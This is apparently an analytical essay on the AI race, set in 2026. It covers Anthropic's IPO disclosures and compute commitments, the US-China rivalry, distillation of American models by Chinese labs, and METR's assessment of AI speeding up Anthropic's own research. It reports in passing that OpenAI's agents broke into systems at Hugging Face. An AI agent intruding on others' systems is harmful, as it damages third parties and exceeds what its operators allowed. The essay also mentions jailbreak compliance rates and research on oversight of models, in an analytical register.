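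His examples show why such a statement would be hard to write. The Kenyan workers were labelling text for OpenAI, and the Dutch scandal happened before Claude existed. To report on its conduct, Anthropic would have to separate the harm it caused from the harm AI in general caused, which is the same problem that makes competitive acceleration hard to measure. Still, a study of competitive acceleration would fit much more naturally in a public risk statement than in a prospectus. If a rival rushes out a dangerous model because of Claude, both companies' conduct affects the people the model injures, although a court might well decide that the rival's choice broke the causal link to Anthropic.

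### What going public forces a company to disclose

Going public forces a company to disclose things it would otherwise keep private, even if a prospectus may be a poor place for self-study. The State of AI made the point about disclosure in June, telling business customers that Anthropic's S-1 registration statement would be the best information they could get about the company. A company is also legally liable for misleading claims in this filing, so investors have more reason to believe it than a blog post or a chief executive's essay.

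Anthropic also had to keep the filing up to date. A first amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In a second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research set by its safety policy (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

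The compute commitments are probably the most useful disclosure for studying the race. Calvin had objected in October to deals worth $500 billion. Mills found $750 billion in the original filing, Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion, and Rijo reports $895.4 billion in the first amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the second amendment.

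The amendment also includes a timetable. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. About half of the $900 billion total comes later. A rival that sees only the total might think it has to find that much quickly, but the timetable spreads Anthropic's cost over almost two decades. Better disclosure could therefore calm the race a little, though $70.7 billion in a single year might still alarm a rival.

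Anthropic's purchases of computing power could speed up or slow down Google, one of its main rivals. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's S-1 filing, lists agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic's payments help fund Google's data centres, but Anthropic is also using computing power that Google might otherwise have used to train Gemini. The two companies' records would probably show which effect is larger.

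### How fundraising feeds the race

Fundraising and racing can reinforce each other. A developer raises money by telling investors that it will be among the leaders, then uses the money to reserve computing power years in advance. It needs revenue to pay for that computing power, and the most obvious way to get it is to keep releasing models that customers prefer to its rivals'. Those releases put pressure on the rivals to raise more money from their own investors.

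Anthropic shows how this can happen even when a company exceeds its forecasts. Fortune reports that in August 2025 it told investors it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028. By the end of September 2026 it had brought in about $33 billion for the year, including $17 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic could have met its old forecasts comfortably without hurrying. But by then it had committed to spend slightly more than $68 billion over the next 12 months, and an average of about $106 billion a year to the end of 2030. Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by more than half to cover that average, before paying its staff or anything else.

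Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Its IPO raised another $79 billion before fees, from 956 million shares sold at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18. Together, these would cover about two years of average commitments without any revenue. Financial pressure comes later and depends on whether growth continues.

Much of Anthropic's revenue could disappear quickly. According to Huxiu, 83% of its 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges, so customers can spend less whenever they find a better model. Anthropic's costs are harder to cut. Mills notes that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and threaten its access to computing power.

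Contracts that commit a developer to a fixed computing bill make it more expensive to delay a model for extra safety tests. For example, a developer with $100 billion in revenue and $70 billion in computing costs has $30 billion left over. If it delays a model and customers cut their usage by 20%, its revenue falls to $80 billion. If it pays only for the computing power it uses, its costs fall to $56 billion and it has $24 billion left. If it has promised to pay the full $70 billion, it has only $10 billion left. The delay costs it $6 billion in the first case and $20 billion in the second. A company may sign such a contract years before it knows what precautions it will need.

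Anthropic also says it has underestimated its computing needs before, which gives it a reason to order too much next time. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, and Rijo links this to its swing from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue grew 45% that quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz partly blames the weaker Claude models for the slowdown, though he also mentions problems with data retention and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the models, losing ground in the race slowed Anthropic's revenue growth within one quarter.

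Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card is dated November 9, nine days before the company set its IPO price. The timing fits both The Straits Times' report that Anthropic was considering a release before the IPO and the idea that fundraising speeds up releases. But Anthropic releases models often, so it might have launched this one in November anyway.

There is also some evidence of the effect on rivals' fundraising. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI sent investors a memo arguing that its infrastructure gave it an edge over Anthropic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was probably responding to the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some observers doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to offer Mythos widely. If The Decoder is right, a rival's model prompted OpenAI to compete for investors by promoting its data centres. Google announced plans to raise $80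 billion for AI infrastructure at around the time that Anthropic first filed for an IPO, but the only link between the two events is their timing.

Anthropic may have been following its rivals more than leading them. By late 2025, OpenAI had already signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, while Anthropic was spending much less. Anthropic's customers also wanted far more computing power than they had a year earlier, so it would have had to buy a lot even without competitors. Its huge commitments are good evidence that slowing down has become more expensive for Anthropic, but weaker evidence that competition made the commitments so large.

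### Why OpenAI's delay is hard to interpret

In 2026, OpenAI also prepared to go public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all filed by June. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms working on OpenAI's offering. By late October, Parekh was describing OpenAI's IPO as "now expected next year".

OpenAI's reasons for delaying its IPO are poorly documented. It might want to protect its safety decisions from stock market pressure, which would contrast with Anthropic, but it might also be waiting for better results or more eager buyers. Hobart notes that AI-related shares had fallen before Anthropic's IPO. Without a clear explanation from OpenAI, the delay is not evidence of restraint.

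Private companies also answer to investors. While both companies were private, OpenAI compared its data centres with Anthropic's in a memo to investors, and Anthropic made its boldest forecast to private investors in 2023. Staying private mainly lets OpenAI avoid the disclosures required of public companies. Outsiders know roughly how large its commitments are, but they don't have audited accounts or a timetable like the one Anthropic had to file. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, outsiders will be able to compare how the two companies describe their need to win.

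### Have investors discouraged self-study?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine but argues that it matters less to him than his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." According to Ortutay, however, Anthropic is presenting the IPO to investors as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The founders write in a letter to shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Both accounts could be true if the company needs a great deal of money to carry out its idea of a safe transition.

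Anthropic has a reason to avoid studying its effect on rivals too closely. The IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors are paying mostly for future growth. Anthropic also warns them that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", a passage Chakravorti highlights. A study showing that Claude had led rivals to cut their testing might be used against it in court. Finding no effect on rivals would also be awkward, because the race to the top depends on Anthropic influencing them.

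To say that investors' expectations have actually suppressed such a study is a much bigger claim, and no public document shows that Anthropic planned one and dropped it to protect its share price. Anthropic also published no estimate of its effect on rivals in 2023, long before it had public shareholders. OpenAI published its findings on GPT-4 and acceleration when Microsoft was already a major investor. In the same month as the IPO, Amodei wrote publicly that being ahead speeds up the field, which he probably would not have done if investors had made the subject off limits.

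Anthropic's new shareholders can't order it to go faster. According to the S-1, a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board. But shareholders can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make employees poorer and future fundraising harder, so the founders still have reasons to care what investors think.

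Anthropic has published so little about its effect on rivals that researchers could hardly detect a decline now that it is a public company. They would learn more from its next public benefit report. Delaware law already requires that report to cover the people Anthropic's conduct affects, so Anthropic could include its influence on other developers without showing that shareholders stand to lose money.

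## The race described as one between the United States and China

Developers tell investors about the American companies they have to beat, but in Washington they talk more about China. If the rival that matters is an authoritarian state, slowing down can look irresponsible, and a company's effect on its American competitors can look minor.

### From rival projects to a rival country

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a late-stage race between AI projects and didn't mention any country. In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, Altman described a choice between a democratic vision for AI and an authoritarian one. He asked the US government for stronger security at AI companies, help with data centres and power, clear rules on exports, and new international bodies to set norms.

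OpenAI took a more urgent tone in its March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It argued that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and pointed to DeepSeek as proof. It asked for federal policy that would override state AI laws, a new approach to export controls, and freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI was in a copyright dispute with newspapers and novelists, and it presented access to training data as a matter of national security, warning that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American developers couldn't.

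Amodei mostly asked for limits on China's access to chips. Amodei (2025) called for "strong export controls" in a January *Wall Street Journal* op-ed. A few weeks later, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* described two worlds that might exist by 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of advanced chips, the United States and China would both have extremely powerful AI, and China might direct more of it to military uses. If China couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Amodei thought well-enforced export controls would determine which world came about. He said the controls were meant to deny China military dominance, not medical advances.

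Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes the same case at greater length. It asks the government to tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI, so that democracies can "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing", though Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition.

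By the autumn, Amodei also wanted the government to help slow down American companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps, "to the extent this is possible". He also kept his older request. In his November essay, he still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips that he wants Congress to pass.

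### The case against stopping

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters."

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is so valuable to them and nobody could enforce a deal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing China as the country most likely to overtake America in AI, with an autocratic government that already runs "a high-tech surveillance state".

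The strongest version of the argument is about what such a government could do with AI. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest their opponents, and some of those people refuse. Anthropic argues that AI could remove this limit. It also asks readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had built Claude Mythos Preview first, in which case the Chinese government could have used the model to hack American infrastructure before anyone else had the same abilities.

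Chinese developers also appear to take fewer precautions. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. So if American companies stopped, the companies that took the lead might be more dangerous because of the models they built as well as whom they served.

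This is a good argument against America stopping alone and permanently. Bauschard (2026) accepts this in *The Race to What?*, a critical reply to Amodei, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A company that spends another month testing a model is unlikely to put either country that far behind.

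Companies decide whether to test a model for a month much more often than they decide whether to stop development. To make the first decision sensibly, a company needs to know how large the American lead over China is.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* compares the frontier models of the two countries, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, considers what export controls and a crackdown on distillation might do next. Their figures vary a lot, as do those from Anthropic and its chief executive:

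| Source | Date | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | DeepSeek was close to American models 7–10 months older |
| Asia Society | 2026 | Two to three months, down from 12–14 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | "At least several months" |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Could grow to as much as nine months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that some of the disagreement is about how to define the gap. Suppose the best American model scores 50 in January, a new one scores 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in August. The Chinese model is seven months behind the American model that scored just below it and one month behind the one that scored just above it. A smooth line joining the two American scores reaches 55 in April, which puts the Chinese model four months behind.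 scaling01 prefers the line, which also shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Raschka's 93 days could overstate or understate the gap between the two countries. He compares open-weight models, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary, so the best Chinese model may be less than 93 days behind. But American companies also have unreleased models, as Anthropic did while it held back Mythos, and these could make the gap wider. A developer's country also doesn't fully determine how far behind its models are. Raschka puts Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's.

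America's lead in computing power looks larger than its lead in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the computing advantage at about ten to one and growing. At the tenfold yearly growth that Anthropic described in 2023, that would be a lead of about a year. This estimate is very rough, because countries don't put all their chips into one model. But if Chinese models are only about three months behind, something other than China's own chips is probably helping them keep up.

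Asia Society points out that the gap shrank while the United States was tightening its export controls. This makes it harder to believe that controls alone will produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it doesn't show that the controls failed, since the gap might have closed completely without them.

### Which rival sets the pace of a release

Three months is a long time compared with the gaps between American companies. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 came out less than a month apart. In two reported cases, people at Anthropic were also focused on an American rival. GPT-6 Astra reportedly led the company to consider a new model, and Axios reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

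Chinese companies can also set the pace of development, especially when their releases are unexpected. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." His post is unusually direct evidence that a Chinese model changed an American company's schedule.

An American company's closest rival will usually be another American company. Suppose a company wants six more weeks to test a model, its nearest American rival is three weeks behind, and the best Chinese lab is three months behind. If the company waits, the American rival will release first, but the Chinese lab will still be behind. The company therefore can't justify refusing the delay by pointing to China, though it might refuse for fear of losing customers. That changes if the company takes an extra six weeks over every model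 and nobody else slows down, because two delays would use up its whole lead over China.

Amodei now accepts a version of this reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's November essay argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China by means other than racing. Bessent's remark, as Axios reports it, excludes this middle course.

In its May paper, Anthropic warned that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies to release models faster, without taking "prudent pre-deployment safety measures". The warning is sound, but American companies are already neck and neck with one another. In Anthropic's more optimistic scenario for 2028, a small number of American labs lead the world by a year or two, but nothing stops them from racing each other. If a company's closest American rival is two weeks behind, a national lead of 18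 months gives the company no extra time to test its models. The lead helps safety only if the American companies slow down together.

### How American releases speed up Chinese labs

Every widely available American model is a source of training data for Chinese developers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in violation of the American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called this distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

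The agencies give the example of Moonshot, which they say used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so on this account a Chinese competitor was using its data within about three months. The agencies also conclude that distillation makes development timelines "significantly shorter". They claim, in effect, that American models speed up the development of Chinese ones, but they don't say by how much.

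The agencies' evidence is uneven. They say that DeepSeek gathered data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, and they include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Neither of those models was public until August 2025 or later, more than six months after R1's release. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the agencies' dates can't all be right.

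Reuters found better documentation of the practice, though not of its effect. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then keep reusing it.

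People who know the subject disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers worried that too much of it would leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

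This disagreement has a large effect on the case for slowing down. Suppose a Chinese lab could match an American model by October on its own, or three months after the model's release by distilling it. If the American company releases the model in January, China catches up in April. If it waits until July, China catches up in October. The American lead is three months either way, but waiting gives everyone six more months to prepare. Releasing the model two months earlier wouldn't lengthen the lead either, because China could copy it two months earlier.

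Now suppose the Chinese lab could have matched the model on its own by May. Then the American company can wait only until February before its lead starts to shrink. So the more Chinese labs depend on distillation, the less America loses by slowing down. Officials who argue that America can't risk a pause weaken their case when they also say that distillation is the core of China's strategy.

The example leaves out smuggled chips, espionage and the possibility that Chinese labs will get better at working alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) include several of these when they divide Chinese capabilities into "homegrown" and "US-derived". They want researchers to estimate the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down, instead of the current gap. They pay particular attention to distillation because it may have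 a large effect and could be relatively easy to fix.

A company can also keep a model from those who would copy it without slowing its own research. Anthropic made Mythos much harder to distil by limiting it to a small group of partners. A company that does this loses revenue, and some of the benefit goes to its American rivals, which may be why companies prefer to ask for laws against distillation.

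### Do developers count this as their own contribution?

Anthropic has written a great deal about distillation, but almost always as something Chinese companies do to it. In the May paper, it calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage" and asks Congress to clarify that it is illegal. In July, the company cited distillation to argue for tighter export controls, as reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

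Anthropic has a fair point that a company is responsible if it breaks the terms of use, but a developer can contribute to a race without being to blame for it. If Kimi-K3 arrived earlier or was better because of Claude Fable 5, releasing Fable 5 sped up a Chinese rival.

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carried an earlier Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. By releasing models to stay ahead, developers therefore add to the danger they cite as a reason to do so.

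To show how important Mythos Preview was, the May paper also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had brought out a Gatling gun. Anthropic uses this as evidence that policymakers should act soon. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic's own release alarmed people in China, the country it is worried about, and might lead them to try harder to catch up. One analyst's comment doesn't establish that, but Anthropic doesn't raise the possibility.

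Anthropic has responded to the problem by restricting whom it serves. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 it became the only frontier developer to refuse service to companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in restricted regions such as China. Anthropic lost sales as a result. But it doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how much its models speed up Chinese labs, or of how much a later or narrower release would slow them. Its two scenarios for 2028 differ in what the US government does, and neither includes Anthropic's own release schedule as a factor.

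This should be one of the easier effects to study, because distillation leaves records on the American developer's servers. Anthropic could compare how quickly Chinese models matched the abilities it released publicly with how quickly they matched those it held back. If they matched both equally fast, distillation would probably matter less than Anthropic says.

American developers also benefit from Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. In January 2025, Amodei expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's more efficient methods and spend the savings on smarter models.

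### Is China in the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, disputes the usual account of China's role in the race. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that China's AI strategy puts long-term development first, while American companies pursue superintelligence. He writes in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." Elsewhere he has called the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage, in which the winner can dominate everyone else, a dangerous fiction that he fears could come true if enough people act on it.

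A self-fulfilling race could begin easily. Suppose Chinese officials mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, but then read that American companies expect to build a decisive military technology by 2028 and want to keep China at least a year behind. Even officials who doubted that AGI was near might fund a serious attempt to build it, and American companies could cite that attempt as proof that they had been right.

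Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a US-China race in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. OpenAI made a similar argument in its request on copyright. The argument may be correct, but the industry has used it to support a wide range of requests that serve its own interests.

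Anthropic's deadlines have also moved. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that in January 2025 Amodei placed the decisive period in 2026–2027, while Anthropic's later paper focuses on 2028. The two dates aren't strictly inconsistent, because Anthropic says it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. But if the decisive moment is always about two years away, there is never a good time for governments to slow down.

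People who think the contest is real have substantial replies. JPMorganChase calls it "fundamentally a two-country race", citing China's engineers, cheap models and huge energy supply. Anthropic writes that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs pursuing frontier AI, and that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The Chinese military is already buying commercial AI systems. Companies can build AGI even if their government isn't seeking it, and a government's aims can change as soon as the technology looks decisive.

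Both sides may be partly right, because "China" can mean the government or the labs. Anthropic itself describes a national programme, AI+, that concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, which is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh says Beijing wants. But Moonshot is about three months behind the frontier and trying to catch up. A better model from an American company puts direct pressure on Moonshot. The effect on the Chinese government is less predictable, and probably greater when American leaders describe the model as a weapon.

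In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for export controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes. Anthropic thinks safety talks will go best if America has a large lead, since a country that is far ahead has more to bargain with. But the measures meant to create that lead may also persuade China that America wants to dominate it, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

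The two governments are talking. Reuters reported that American and Chinese officials met in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. In September, during a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi were expecting to meet again at a summit in Shenzhen in November, two days after Washington announced further limits on China's access to chips.

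A hotline is a modest achievement, and neither country has to slow down to use it. It could still help if AI agents from one country broke into systems in the other, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and the victim had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. The hotline doesn't test Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause. The United States would have to offer a pause that both sides could verify and see how China responded.

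## Measurements of AI speeding up a company's own research

In 2026, Anthropic published several estimates of how much its models speed up its own work, but it doesn't appear to have published any of how much they speed up Chinese labs. Axios had reported in May that the company committed to releasing detailed information about how new AI tools had accelerated its work.

Internal acceleration has turned out to be fairly hard to measure, even though the company owns all the records. Engineers can produce far more code without the company's models improving any faster, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

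### What Anthropic counted

The Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published its figures on June 4, 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* combines public benchmarks with data from inside the company:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025 | Doesn't show how useful the code was |
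| Code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Researchers' output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Four times as much (median of 130 employees, March 2026) | Employees estimated it themselves |
| Claude's success on open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another copy of Claude judged success |
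| Length of task that AI models can complete | Doubling about every four months, previously seven | Describes models, not the company's pace |

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40% of the week writing code, and AI now does all of it instantly. The other 60% of the job takes as long as before, so the researcher finishes projects only 1.67 times as fast.

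But that researcher would also produce only 1.67 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much, so they have presumably moved towards work that requires more code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The new code may also not be as good, since many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and only about as good by the following spring.

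The figures on task length come from METR's tests, which estimate how long a person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic gives three examples: about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These examples show very fast progress but not acceleration, because task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. The evidence of acceleration comes from comparing recent models with much older ones.

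Anthropic also regularly asks Claude to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This means that Claude got much better at one kind of optimization, and Anthropic warns in a footnote against treating the number as a speed-up in real training. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, misread the result as meaning that Claude could run its own code 52 times faster.

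Two of the studies come closer to measuring research itself. In one, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

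The other study looked at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to each moment and asked what it would do next. By April 2026, suggestions from Anthropic's best model beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time, so the 64% result does not show that Claude is close to replacing researchers' judgement.

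Mark Riedl, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic does benefit from appearing to have a technology that builds itself, but it published most of the objections to its own numbers, which is some evidence against the charge. The bigger problem is that none of these numbers measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

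### METR's objections to an earlier survey

Anthropic had already relied on an employee survey in its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that its models posed very little danger of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and published its criticism in May. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

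METR also had a more basic objection, that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and so had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed research up before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

The March poll was larger, with 130 people, but respondents still had to imagine how much they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat below four.

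People may also report how much AI speeds up their tasks, when what matters is how much it increases the value of their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI tools made them a median of three times faster but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In an example from Anthropic's report, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so Anthropic didn't gain four years of an engineer's most valuable work.

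### METR inside Anthropic

METR got much better evidence from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when a team worked at Anthropic in an arrangement close to that of an embedded evaluator. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and how much employees used AI. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves, but they hadn't asked to.

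In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It had ten business days of access to the model and five test tasks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before publication. The November assessment was a big change because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. An Associated Press report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said the company was developing its systems "around twice as quickly", omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

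The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of an index, designed by Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate could fall anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

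Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's scores rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to five months of extra progress, but the later Opus 4.7 was back on it. Based on released models alone, Mythos could reasonably have been considered a single jump. METR's data on newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

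When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's scores in 2024 and 2025 may have understated its models, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

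### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

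Their accounts suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. AI can make people work much faster even if it would do research poorly by itself. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and similarly, two models in Epoch AI's trial failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

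Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

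Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

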